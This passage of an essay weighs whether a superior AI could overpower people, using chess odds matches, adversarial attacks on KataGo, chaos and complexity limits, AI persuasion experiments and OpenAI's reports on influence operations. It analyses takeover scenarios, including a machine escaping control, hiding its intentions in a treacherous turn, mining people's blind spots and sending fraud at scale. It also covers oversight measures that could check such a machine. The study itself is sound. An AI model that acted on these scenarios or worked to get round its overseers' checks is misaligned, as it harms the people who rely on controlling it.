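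The event described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) is better evidence. The players met at a chess club, competed for prize money and had 90 minutes each, under conditions that ruled out cheating. Leela played without a rook, took only seconds over its moves and ran up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. By the Elo formula, this score of 71 per cent corresponds to a rating of 2321, which is 155 points above its opponents' average and about the level of a strong amateur master. Most of the opponents were between 12 and 23 years old and probably better than their ratings, so the figure may be too low.

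From such results the project estimates that, in slow games, Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook, and with one rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight. If its full strength is 3600, the missing knight lowers its rating by about 1,000 points and the missing rook by about 1,200, though some of this loss comes from moving so quickly. By the same estimates, Carlsen, who could hardly ever beat Leela on equal terms, would score almost 80 per cent against it in a slow match at knight odds.

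### How skill makes up for material

An ordinary engine chooses its moves assuming that the opponent will reply perfectly. This works badly when the engine is a rook down, because every move loses against perfect replies, which leaves little basis for choosing positions that are difficult for the opponent over easy ones. The odds versions assume a fallible opponent. Kaufman explains in the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that their developers tuned them against programs that simulate human masters and grandmasters.

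They also avoid exchanging pieces. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, points out that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. A full board also creates more chances for mistakes, and mistakes decided the games in Jerusalem. Nobody with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by another engine, beat Leela there at rook odds, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Opponents' small errors gradually reduced Leela's disadvantage until one serious error made the game close.

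The stronger player therefore made up for the missing rook by exploiting the opponent's errors. An opponent who made none would have won every time, because some positions are lost however skilled the player is. Outside chess, too, a machine short of resources would depend on people making mistakes, and it would need a good model of which mistakes they make.

### Why fast games favour the engine

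Leela plays quickly whatever the time limit, so extra time helps only the human. Playing without a rook against top grandmasters, it had a performance rating of 2909 in blitz, but 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. The difference is close to 600 points, somewhat more than the usual gap of about 500 between the quality of blitz and slow chess. A player rated 2600 at both speeds could expect to score about 14 per cent against it in blitz and 83 per cent in a slow game.

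Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public challenge held that year, with $300 for the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela started without its queen and its opponents without a knight. After 300 games, mostly against international masters (the rank below grandmaster), Leela had scored over 86 per cent. Kaufman then gave players an extra second per move on top of their three minutes. This helped a great deal because beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, but several grandmasters still failed. Xiong won the prize by 20 to 14, after losing the first day.

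Leela beat most experts without a queen and with no compensation when they had one minute for the whole game. Kaufman reported in the thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that it won 338 games, drew 50 and lost 58 against players with online ratings above 3000 at that speed. He added that the best players needed only one extra second per move, or two minutes instead of one, to come out ahead.

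With a large enough handicap, even beginners can win. One commenter on *some data from leelapieceodds*, a blog post that charts thousands of online games, had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess. The commenter beat Leela after several attempts when it started without both bishops and both knights. The post's author suspects that the online statistics overstate Leela's strength, because the author has won somewhat more often than they would predict.

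The same author recommends playing Leela to anyone who believes that structural advantages usually outweigh intelligence. The games count against a simple version of that belief, since a rook is a huge advantage and the world's best players lost with it at blitz. But they also show that a strong player with time to use the advantage usually wins. A much faster mind, such as Vinge's prisoner, could force people to decide quickly, as blitz players must. People could slow the process down, for example by waiting a month before acting on a machine's advice. That would help where delay is acceptable, but not during a cyberattack or a war.

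### Weak players who beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, weaker players have beaten superhuman programs without any handicap. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program solely to beat it. The attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how that copy would evaluate any position. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

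The attacker won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

The attacker does not play Go well. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the whole group. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture.

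A score of 97.3 per cent against KataGo would put the attacker about 620 Elo points above it. But human amateurs beat the attacker, and KataGo beats professionals. As in rock-paper-scissors, no ranking fits all three results. Elo ratings depend on the assumption that skill lies on a single scale, and so does any argument that a mind far enough up the scale must beat everyone below it.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional given that handicap would almost never lose to anyone. Knowing one weakness let Pelrine overcome a disadvantage in both general skill and resources.

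### Whether defences closed the gap

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against one later version. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50 per cent more training. The retrained attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games against the improved KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, and 17.5 per cent of 40 games when it ran 100,000. The attacker still captured ring-shaped groups, but in a slightly different way.

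*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences that were more thorough. In the first, the program trained on positions from the known attack. In the second, attacker and defender trained against each other over many rounds. The third replaced the program's neural network with one of a different design, in case the old design had caused the weakness. Defended programs could resist the attack they had trained for, but they remained vulnerable to new ones. Attacks on a defended program took more computing, and Wang and colleagues think that far more training of this kind might eventually make the computing needed to exploit KataGo impractical.

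The attacks on KataGo are good evidence that a system can be superhuman on average and still have a blind spot that a much weaker opponent can use. They are weaker evidence that people could find such a blind spot in time. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years without noticing this one before another machine discovered it. The attacker also needed a copy of KataGo that never learned from its losses and would play as many games as the researchers wanted.

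AI developers do have that kind of access to their own systems, which favours them over any opponent in a real conflict. But they would lose it if a system escaped their control, and a system that kept learning could correct a weakness after its first defeat. A machine with an accurate simulation of a person could also use the method to find that person's blind spots, much as Leela's odds versions trained on simulated masters.

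### Human and computer on the same side

In his 1993 essay, Vinge proposed allowing teams of humans and computers into chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone, and he wanted to know whether a person could use that power "to get something even better". He hoped such tournaments would help research on intelligence amplification, the way admitting computers had helped AI research. According to Reason's *Rainbows and Artificial Intelligence*, he repeated the proposal years later and noted that former world champion Garry Kasparov had made it too.

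In 1998 Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each player used a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the computers seem to have narrowed the gap between them. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Their advantage was knowing how to query several engines and when to trust each one.

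That advantage depended on engines having weaknesses that people could spot, and engines have since lost most of them. At normal speed, someone who overrules a top engine today usually makes its play worse. People may still add a little in correspondence chess, where players can use engines and have days for each move, because they can choose which lines the engine examines in depth. Whether they do is hard to tell, because nearly all top-level correspondence games end in draws and an engine left alone would probably draw most of them too.

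So human players did add something to the engines, but only for a time, and they added less as the engines improved. This counts against the hope that a person will always add something to a machine. It is weaker evidence against Vinge's wider idea of amplification, which also included much closer links between people and computers than a player consulting a screen.

The odds matches test unaided people against a machine. They have to forbid outside help because a human with an engine is still far stronger than a human without one. Kaufman would have refused the $300 prize to anyone he suspected of using an engine. A beginner who was a rook ahead and copied moves from a free phone engine would beat Leela almost every time. If people had other AI systems of similar ability on their side, and could trust them, even a small advantage in resources might be decisive.

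### Hidden cards and private promises

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, but real-world opponents keep secrets. Poker involves both secrets and bluffing. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It won about $1.77 million in chips, or almost $15 a hand, with compulsory bets of $50 and $100.

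Wang and colleagues cite Libratus's poker victory as a success for counterfactual regret minimisation, a method in which a program plays against itself, calculates how much better each alternative choice would have done, and then makes the better choices more often. In a two-player game like this one, the process approaches a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Libratus therefore bluffed successfully without reading its opponents' faces or characters. Overnight, it also computed fixes for weaknesses that the professionals had been probing, whereas the copy of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked never changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that related methods might produce safer Go programs, but the original method is hard to scale to games with so many possible positions.

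Diplomacy is closer to politics, because its seven players compete to control a map of Europe and make private agreements that they are free to break. In 2022 Meta announced Cicero, a program that combined a language model with a planning system and played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

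Cicero shows that a machine can win cooperation from people who have no obligation to help it, an ability that neither chess nor poker tests. However, it ranked only in the top tenth, well short of superhuman, and the players had only a game to lose. They also had to ally with somebody to do well, whereas governments and companies can refuse to deal with a stranger and can check who is making the offer.

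### What carries over to the world

The games are good evidence that superior skill can overcome a large disadvantage in resources, especially when the weaker player has little time, and that a system that is superior on average can still lose to someone who knows its weaknesses. The sizes of the handicap and the skill gap don't translate into anything outside the game, since there is no known way to measure the value of an army or a legal system in rating points.

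Leela plays millions of practice games a week under the same rules as its real games. No machine can rehearse a seizure of power in this way, because people would change their laws and defences in response to each attempt. A machine could practise some parts, such as breaking into copies of common software, and might gain an advantage similar to Leela's in those parts.

Chess also protects the human by giving each side one move at a time, so even a machine that thinks a thousand times faster has to wait for its opponent to move. In a real conflict it could act many times before anyone replied, or in many places at once. But people would not be limited to the kinds of move the machine has. An engineer who distrusts an AI system can try to unplug it, which Nakamura could not do to beat Leela.

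People would have to realise they were in a contest with a machine before they could refuse to take part. A player can be losing without detecting any danger, as KataGo was when it estimated that it would probably win games it was losing. If a machine hid its intentions, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, people might keep cooperating with it because they too saw no danger.

Sometimes the weaker side needs only to avoid losing. In the thread about Nakamura's rook-odds match, Pablo Restrepo, an amateur, reports that he drew five of his 14 blitz games against Leela at the same odds. In two of the draws, he locked the pawns together and then moved his king back and forth between two squares for dozens of moves, and Leela found no way through. People already control the world, so a draw like this would be as good as a win for them. But a chess game ends when the same position has occurred three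 times and a player claims the draw. Outside chess, no such rule would apply, and a machine could wait for somebody to give it an opening.

Match scores are also averages over many games, while a struggle for control might allow no second attempt. Suppose a machine had a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten separate contests, and any defeat would expose it and lead people to shut it down. Its chance of winning all ten would be about 35 per cent. If people, rather than the machine, would lose control after a single defeat, their chances would be far worse, because they would be much less likely to win each contest.

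## What no intelligence could predict or compute

No amount of skill wins a lost position in chess. Physics and mathematics likewise make some things impossible for any mind. People sometimes cite these limits as reasons not to fear a superintelligence, since the limits would apply to a machine as much as to us.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two kinds of task at which a machine could hardly outdo people. Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Others are so hard that neither people nor machines could do them well. But if the limit on performance at a task lies far above human ability, a machine could outdo people long before reaching it.

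### Chaos

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. He wrote that it would see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson reply that no measurement is exact, and that in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, are less accurate after about ten days than historical averages for the place.

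Better instruments improve weather forecasts surprisingly little. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and a superintelligence measures the atmosphere a million times more accurately than we do. A million is about 2^20, so its error would take 20 doublings, or 40 days, to grow as large as the one we start with now. A forecast that now fails after 10 days would fail after 50, and a further millionfold improvement would add only another 40 days. The real gain would probably be smaller, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster than errors in the position of a storm.

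Heninger (2023) calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers. Since 5^12 is about 244 million, an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a bumper in 12 bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from removing the initial error completely.

Averages are often easier to predict than individual events. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer there than January. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find statistical patterns we have missed, although in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

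If human brains are chaotic, people might be harder to manipulate, because a machine could not be sure how they would respond. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks can behave either chaotically or regularly. Nobody knows which is more typical of the whole brain. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) recounts a story in which a machine confined to a box says something that makes its listener take a slightly different tone with the next person they meet, starting a chain of events too intricate for any human to understand. No machine could plan such a chain if each event multiplied the uncertainty.

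Cruder manipulation does not require predicting how any one person will respond. If a fraudulent message persuades one recipient in a thousand, and a machine sends it to 10,000 people who respond independently, the chance that at least one of them will be persuaded is more than 99.99 per cent.

Chaos might also make it harder to create a superintelligence by copying a brain, one of Chalmers's routes to AI. Heninger and Johnson argue that if neurons amplify tiny uncertainties, engineers might have to simulate proteins or even atoms. However, an emulation only has to behave as some person might, not predict what a particular person will do next. In any case, AI developers are not copying brains.

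### Limits on computing

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices is one of the most common operations in computing. For two matrices with n rows and n columns, the usual method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 others had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. The exponent cannot be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2.

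The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains how OpenAI's models established this. In October they proved that methods with this exponent exist, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then constructed one independently. In November the models proved that no method can do better. At very large sizes, multiplying matrices with ten times as many rows and columns therefore takes at least 10^2.25, or about 178, times as much work, whatever algorithm anyone invents. With an exponent of 2, it would have taken 100 times as much.

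This limit leaves much room for improvement. According to Maier, any method needs at least half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million for 10,000 rows and columns. The usual method needs a trillion. Maier expects the result to make no difference to practical computing. The limit is the same for people and machines, so whoever has more chips can still do more.

For some calculations, the number of steps grows much faster. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix is ad − bc. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives the permanent, ad + bc. For a matrix with 13 rows and columns, both expressions have more than six billion terms. The determinant has an efficient shortcut, meaning one in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the matrix's size. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that Anthropic's model Claude proved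 the permanent has no efficient shortcut that uses only additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved the same result.

Other supposed limits were only conjectures. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. From 1999 many computer scientists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time any method needs must grow exponentially with n. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a method whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports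 that the method beats trying every combination only with more than 10^10000 variables, so it has no practical use. But the result shows that a better mathematician can overturn an assumption about what is impossible, and that a proven limit is much safer to rely on.

### Hard in theory, easy in practice

Computer scientists usually call a problem hard because of its worst cases, but the cases that matter in practice may be much easier. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, a saving of less than a hundredth of one per cent. They needed until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years on one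 computer, to prove that Helsgaun's route was the shortest, although it would have been good enough for a delivery company from the start.

Ryan Williams of MIT, whom OpenAI chose to check its 3-SAT work, also says in an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* that people solve such problems all the time and use them to verify other systems, although the worst cases remain hard. Walsh, who gives computational complexity as one of his reasons to doubt a singularity, grants that AI often uses methods that work well enough in practice. He adds that even approximate methods will fail on some problems. Those problems would protect people only if a machine had to solve them to win.

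Encryption is the main case in which people rely on a calculation taking an attacker too long. It has to take too long almost every time, and nobody has proved that it does for the ciphers in common use. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, warn about what could happen if AI solves the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. The danger would come from a fast, practical way of solving such problems. Aaronson thinks the answer to P versus NP is probably no and that a proof is not far off, but such a proof would not make any particular cipher safe. He expects new algorithms to break some of the ciphers in use today.

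No intelligence could break the one-time pad, a cipher in which two people share a random key as long as their message and use it only once. The encrypted text is equally consistent with every message of that length, so an eavesdropper learns nothing from it about which one was sent. To read the message, a superintelligence would have to steal the key or deceive one of the two people, which the cipher cannot prevent.

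### Why thinking cannot replace experiments

Ord lists the need for experiments as a limit of intelligence itself. Suppose a million theories fit the existing evidence equally well, and each new experiment has a yes-or-no result. Someone who tested the theories one at a time might need almost a million experiments. The best possible experiment rules out half of the remaining theories, so even a perfect reasoner needs about 20 experiments to be sure of finding the right one.

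If each of 20 experiments takes a month, doing them one after another takes 20 months. A machine with enough equipment could sometimes choose all 20 in advance, run them side by side and have the answer in a month, but no sooner. The need for experiments therefore delays a machine most when they are slow and each depends on the result of the last. If the machine can achieve its goals with existing knowledge, it faces no such delay, and people gain no extra time.

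Ord also points to limited resources. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and growth beyond it would be slow. A civilisation that spread in all directions at a constant speed would reach only eight times as much space in twice the time. But the Sun alone gives out about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses.

### Whether intelligence has a maximum

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks whether there is a highest possible intelligence. The formal measure he and Legg devised runs from zero to one, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest score any agent could have. No computer can run AIXI, but machines could get closer and closer to it.

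A maximum level of intelligence would seem to rule out an intelligence explosion. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, nobody could be more intelligent than a player who never loses, however fast computers became. Chess also has a perfect strategy, though calculating it is far beyond any practical computer. But Hutter points out that near the maximum, a tiny advantage might still decide who survives or holds power, as a fraction of a second decides a race. He doubts that humans are already near the maximum but cannot rule it out. If we were, machines could surpass us only in speed and information, and we could understand them by replaying their actions in slow motion.

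Hutter also describes how an explosion might look to outsiders. He imagines a society of software minds that turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. At first, outsiders could record its activity and study it with a growing delay. Later they could measure only crude statistical properties. Perfectly compressed data looks like random noise, so the society might eventually look like noise too. The minds inside might not notice an explosion either. If their whole world sped up evenly, it would feel the same to them, and the world outside would seem to slow down.

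The outcome for people is much worse if the society expands and converts more and more matter into computers. People would then have to compete with it for resources, and Hutter thinks they could probably only flee, and not for long. A limit on intelligence would not remove this danger, because it comes from how much matter the society takes and would exist even if the computers never became more efficient.

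### Beating an opponent without seeing the future

To dominate people, a machine only has to predict and plan better than they do, even if its predictions are poor by an absolute standard. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos would limit a superintelligence, but argues that the superintelligence could still outsmart humanity and take over. In June 1944 Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the storms over the English Channel, which their German counterparts did not expect. Several German commanders were away from their posts when the invasion came. A forecast of a day or two was enough to give the Allies an advantage, although neither side could have predicted the weather a month ahead. The Allies owed this advantage largely to better weather reports from the Atlantic, which suggests that people could weaken a more intelligent opponent by denying it information.

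An intelligence can also often control something without predicting it. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that an advanced system asked to solve a problem would choose plans that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable. Pinball is a fair test of this, since Heninger chose the game to show the limits of skill. A commenter on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* replies that control usually means avoiding situations that require genius. Expert players do this by catching the ball on a raised flipper, letting it come to rest and aiming the next shot. Stopping the ball removes the accumulated uncertainty, so experts can score far more than beginners even though neither can predict the ball's path through a dozen bounces.

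The reply holds for pinball only because the player has flippers. While the ball is among the bumpers, the player can do little but wait. Steering requires frequent information and strong enough corrections. If an error doubles every two days, someone who can reset it every two days keeps it from growing beyond twice its original size. Someone who has to wait 40 days faces an error about a million times larger than the original. A machine with constant access to the world could steer events it could not foresee, and people could make this much harder by restricting its access. The same reasoning applies to people overseeing an AI system, who do not have to predict everything it will do if they can check on it often and stop it.

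### Whether anyone can see past the singularity

Vinge was more concerned with our own inability to predict what superhuman minds would do. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes his observation that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine what technology would bring.

Yampolskiy also quotes Bostrom's reply that some things would remain predictable. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to colonise space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were many competing agents, economic reasoning would explain part of their behaviour. Because people would create the first superintelligence, anyone who knew its makers' values might predict what kind of world it would produce. This last prediction is the weakest because it assumes that the makers could give the machine their values, which Yudkowsky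 and Soares deny.

In another reply, Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics at least let us exclude some futures. For example, nobody expects even a superintelligence to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. How much we can exclude depends on how complete our knowledge is. Yampolskiy quotes a warning that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, and that we have little reason to think we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

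Yampolskiy turns the reasoning of Yudkowsky's event-horizon school into a short proof that nobody can predict every action of a superintelligence, even if they know its goals. Anyone who could do so would be as intelligent as the machine, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. The proof rules out only perfect prediction by an unaided person. A beginner can predict a chess champion's move when only one move is legal, and someone who could run a copy of the machine might predict much more without being more intelligent.

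Yampolskiy distinguishes predicting the outcome from predicting the steps that lead to it, as Yudkowsky did with Deep Blue. But a prediction that the machine will win is reliable only if the machine is superior in every situation it might face, and KataGo was not.

In mathematics, people can sometimes check the outcome without understanding the steps. Aaronson thinks it may take years to understand the new proofs from AI companies, but he already treats them as correct, partly because the companies can provide certificates from Lean, a program that checks every step. Plans for the real world have side effects that no proof checker can check. Yampolskiy writes that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe. Someone who can predict only that a machine will achieve its goal does not know which way it will use.

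## Evidence from persuasion trials, science and cyberattacks

Bostrom's list of abilities that could bring a machine to power includes social manipulation, technological research and hacking. Current AI systems can do some of each. Unlike players in a game, the people and institutions these systems deal with can ignore them, change the rules or call for help.

### Persuading strangers

Experiments up to 2025 gave little sign that AI was more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found an average difference between AI and people of 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Results varied widely depending on the model, the topic and the design of the conversation.

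Newer models have since been more persuasive than much stronger human competitors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

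Compared with the neutral chat, the AI persuaders moved opinion by about 13 points. Every group of people did worse.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

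The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching made no clear difference, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

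In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

### Where the advantage comes from

The AI persuaded people mainly by writing more. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it lost its lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the human and AI groups, persuaders who made more claims changed opinions more, and the claims did not have to be true. Participants could hardly tell which partners had given them false information.

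This kind of advantage depends on speed, so it is closer to Vinge's weak superhumanity than to his strong superhumanity. People could remove much of it by slowing the exchange, as chess players did against Leela with an extra second per move. The experiment may also have exaggerated the gap, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply.

An earlier and larger set of experiments also found that facts mattered more than insight into the listener. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Training models to persuade made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the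 individual added less than one point. This is evidence against the idea that a machine could get people to do anything by understanding each of them perfectly, though it comes from short conversations with models that knew only a few facts about their listeners.

The models were less accurate when they were more persuasive. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to rely on information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

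Making a model larger helped only modestly. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points, so a thousandfold increase would add just under 5 if the trend continued. Developers could probably gain more by other means. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because their later training differed. A small open model also matched one of those versions once the researchers added a system that selected its most persuasive replies, so a lead in persuasion may be hard to keep.

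### Fading effects and wary listeners

Most of the change in opinion wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their later participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

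A lasting shift of 1.9 points could still matter in a close vote if enough people had the conversation. If only one voter in 20 did, average opinion across the electorate would move by less than a tenth of a point. Participants in these trials were paid, and few people would otherwise spend a quarter of an hour discussing policy with a machine. Repeated conversations might strengthen the effect, but nobody has tested this over months.

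Listeners in most of these trials lost nothing by changing their minds. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave listeners a reason to resist. Their main experiment, with 1,242 people, paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders for steering them towards an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5 per cent of the time, and the answer human persuaders argued for 59.9 per cent of the time. When Claude argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers got about 15 fewer answers right in every 100 than people who took the quiz alone. When human persuaders did so, quiz takers got about 8 fewer right.

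Quiz takers became warier of Claude as the quiz went on. Its lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point with each later question. After people had confidently kept to a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, they followed its later advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6. Human persuaders lost no trust in the same situation. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model tested in a follow-up, did not clearly beat human persuaders overall.

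Experience therefore offers some protection, at least against the models of 2024. But a quiz taker often knows enough to notice a false argument, whereas someone taking advice on an investment or a security policy may not learn for years that it was bad, and by then the adviser may have achieved its aim.

### From opinions to actions

A machine that needed human helpers would have to get people to act, which is different from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk with an AI and then gave them the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

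The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was the best method for changing opinions. It was the worst of eight methods for getting people to sign, though it still raised the share who signed by 16.2 points. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but it increased signing mostly among those who already did.

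If this pattern holds for more serious actions, an AI looking for helpers would do better to mobilise sympathisers than to convert opponents. Cortés similarly built his army from people who already resented the Aztecs. However, signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, so the result is weak evidence about whether an AI could get someone to break the law or betray an employer.

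All these trials show AI's superiority at a task, which is the first grade of dominance. To show that AI can outmanoeuvre opponents, a trial would need people who were trying to stop it and could take advice, check its claims and warn one another. None of the participants had those advantages, and nobody argued the other side.

### Influence campaigns in the field

Real propagandists face some of the resistance that the trials leave out. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

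The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They hired local people to interview experts and write reports, apparently without telling them who was behind it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these employees, not AI, produced much of the centre's published work. The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

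The operators' most successful trick hardly depended on AI. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A local outlet reported that one event took place. After the story reached Poland, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

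The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, but these comments attracted little attention.

OpenAI rated the campaigns on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* lists ratings of 5 for the Russian operation, 4 for the Iranian articles and 2 for the comments. The parts that used real employees and established news outlets spread further than the comments, which most resembled mass automated persuasion.

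The Russian operation was the first that OpenAI had rated as high as 5. None of the five campaigns the company described in May 2024 scored above 2, according to SC Media's *OpenAI report reveals threat actors using ChatGPT in influence operations*. But other campaigns in 2026 still achieved very little. OpenAI reported in August that an elaborate Russian operation, which included a website of misattributed academic work, seemed to have reached only small audiences. It also placed a Chinese campaign in the lowest category because most of the posts it found got little or no response.

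The operators' own reports are a poor guide to their influence. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes that they asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. OpenAI's record, by contrast, can understate such operations, because it includes only campaigns that used its products and that it caught. It would omit more skilful operators, or those running open models on their own machines.

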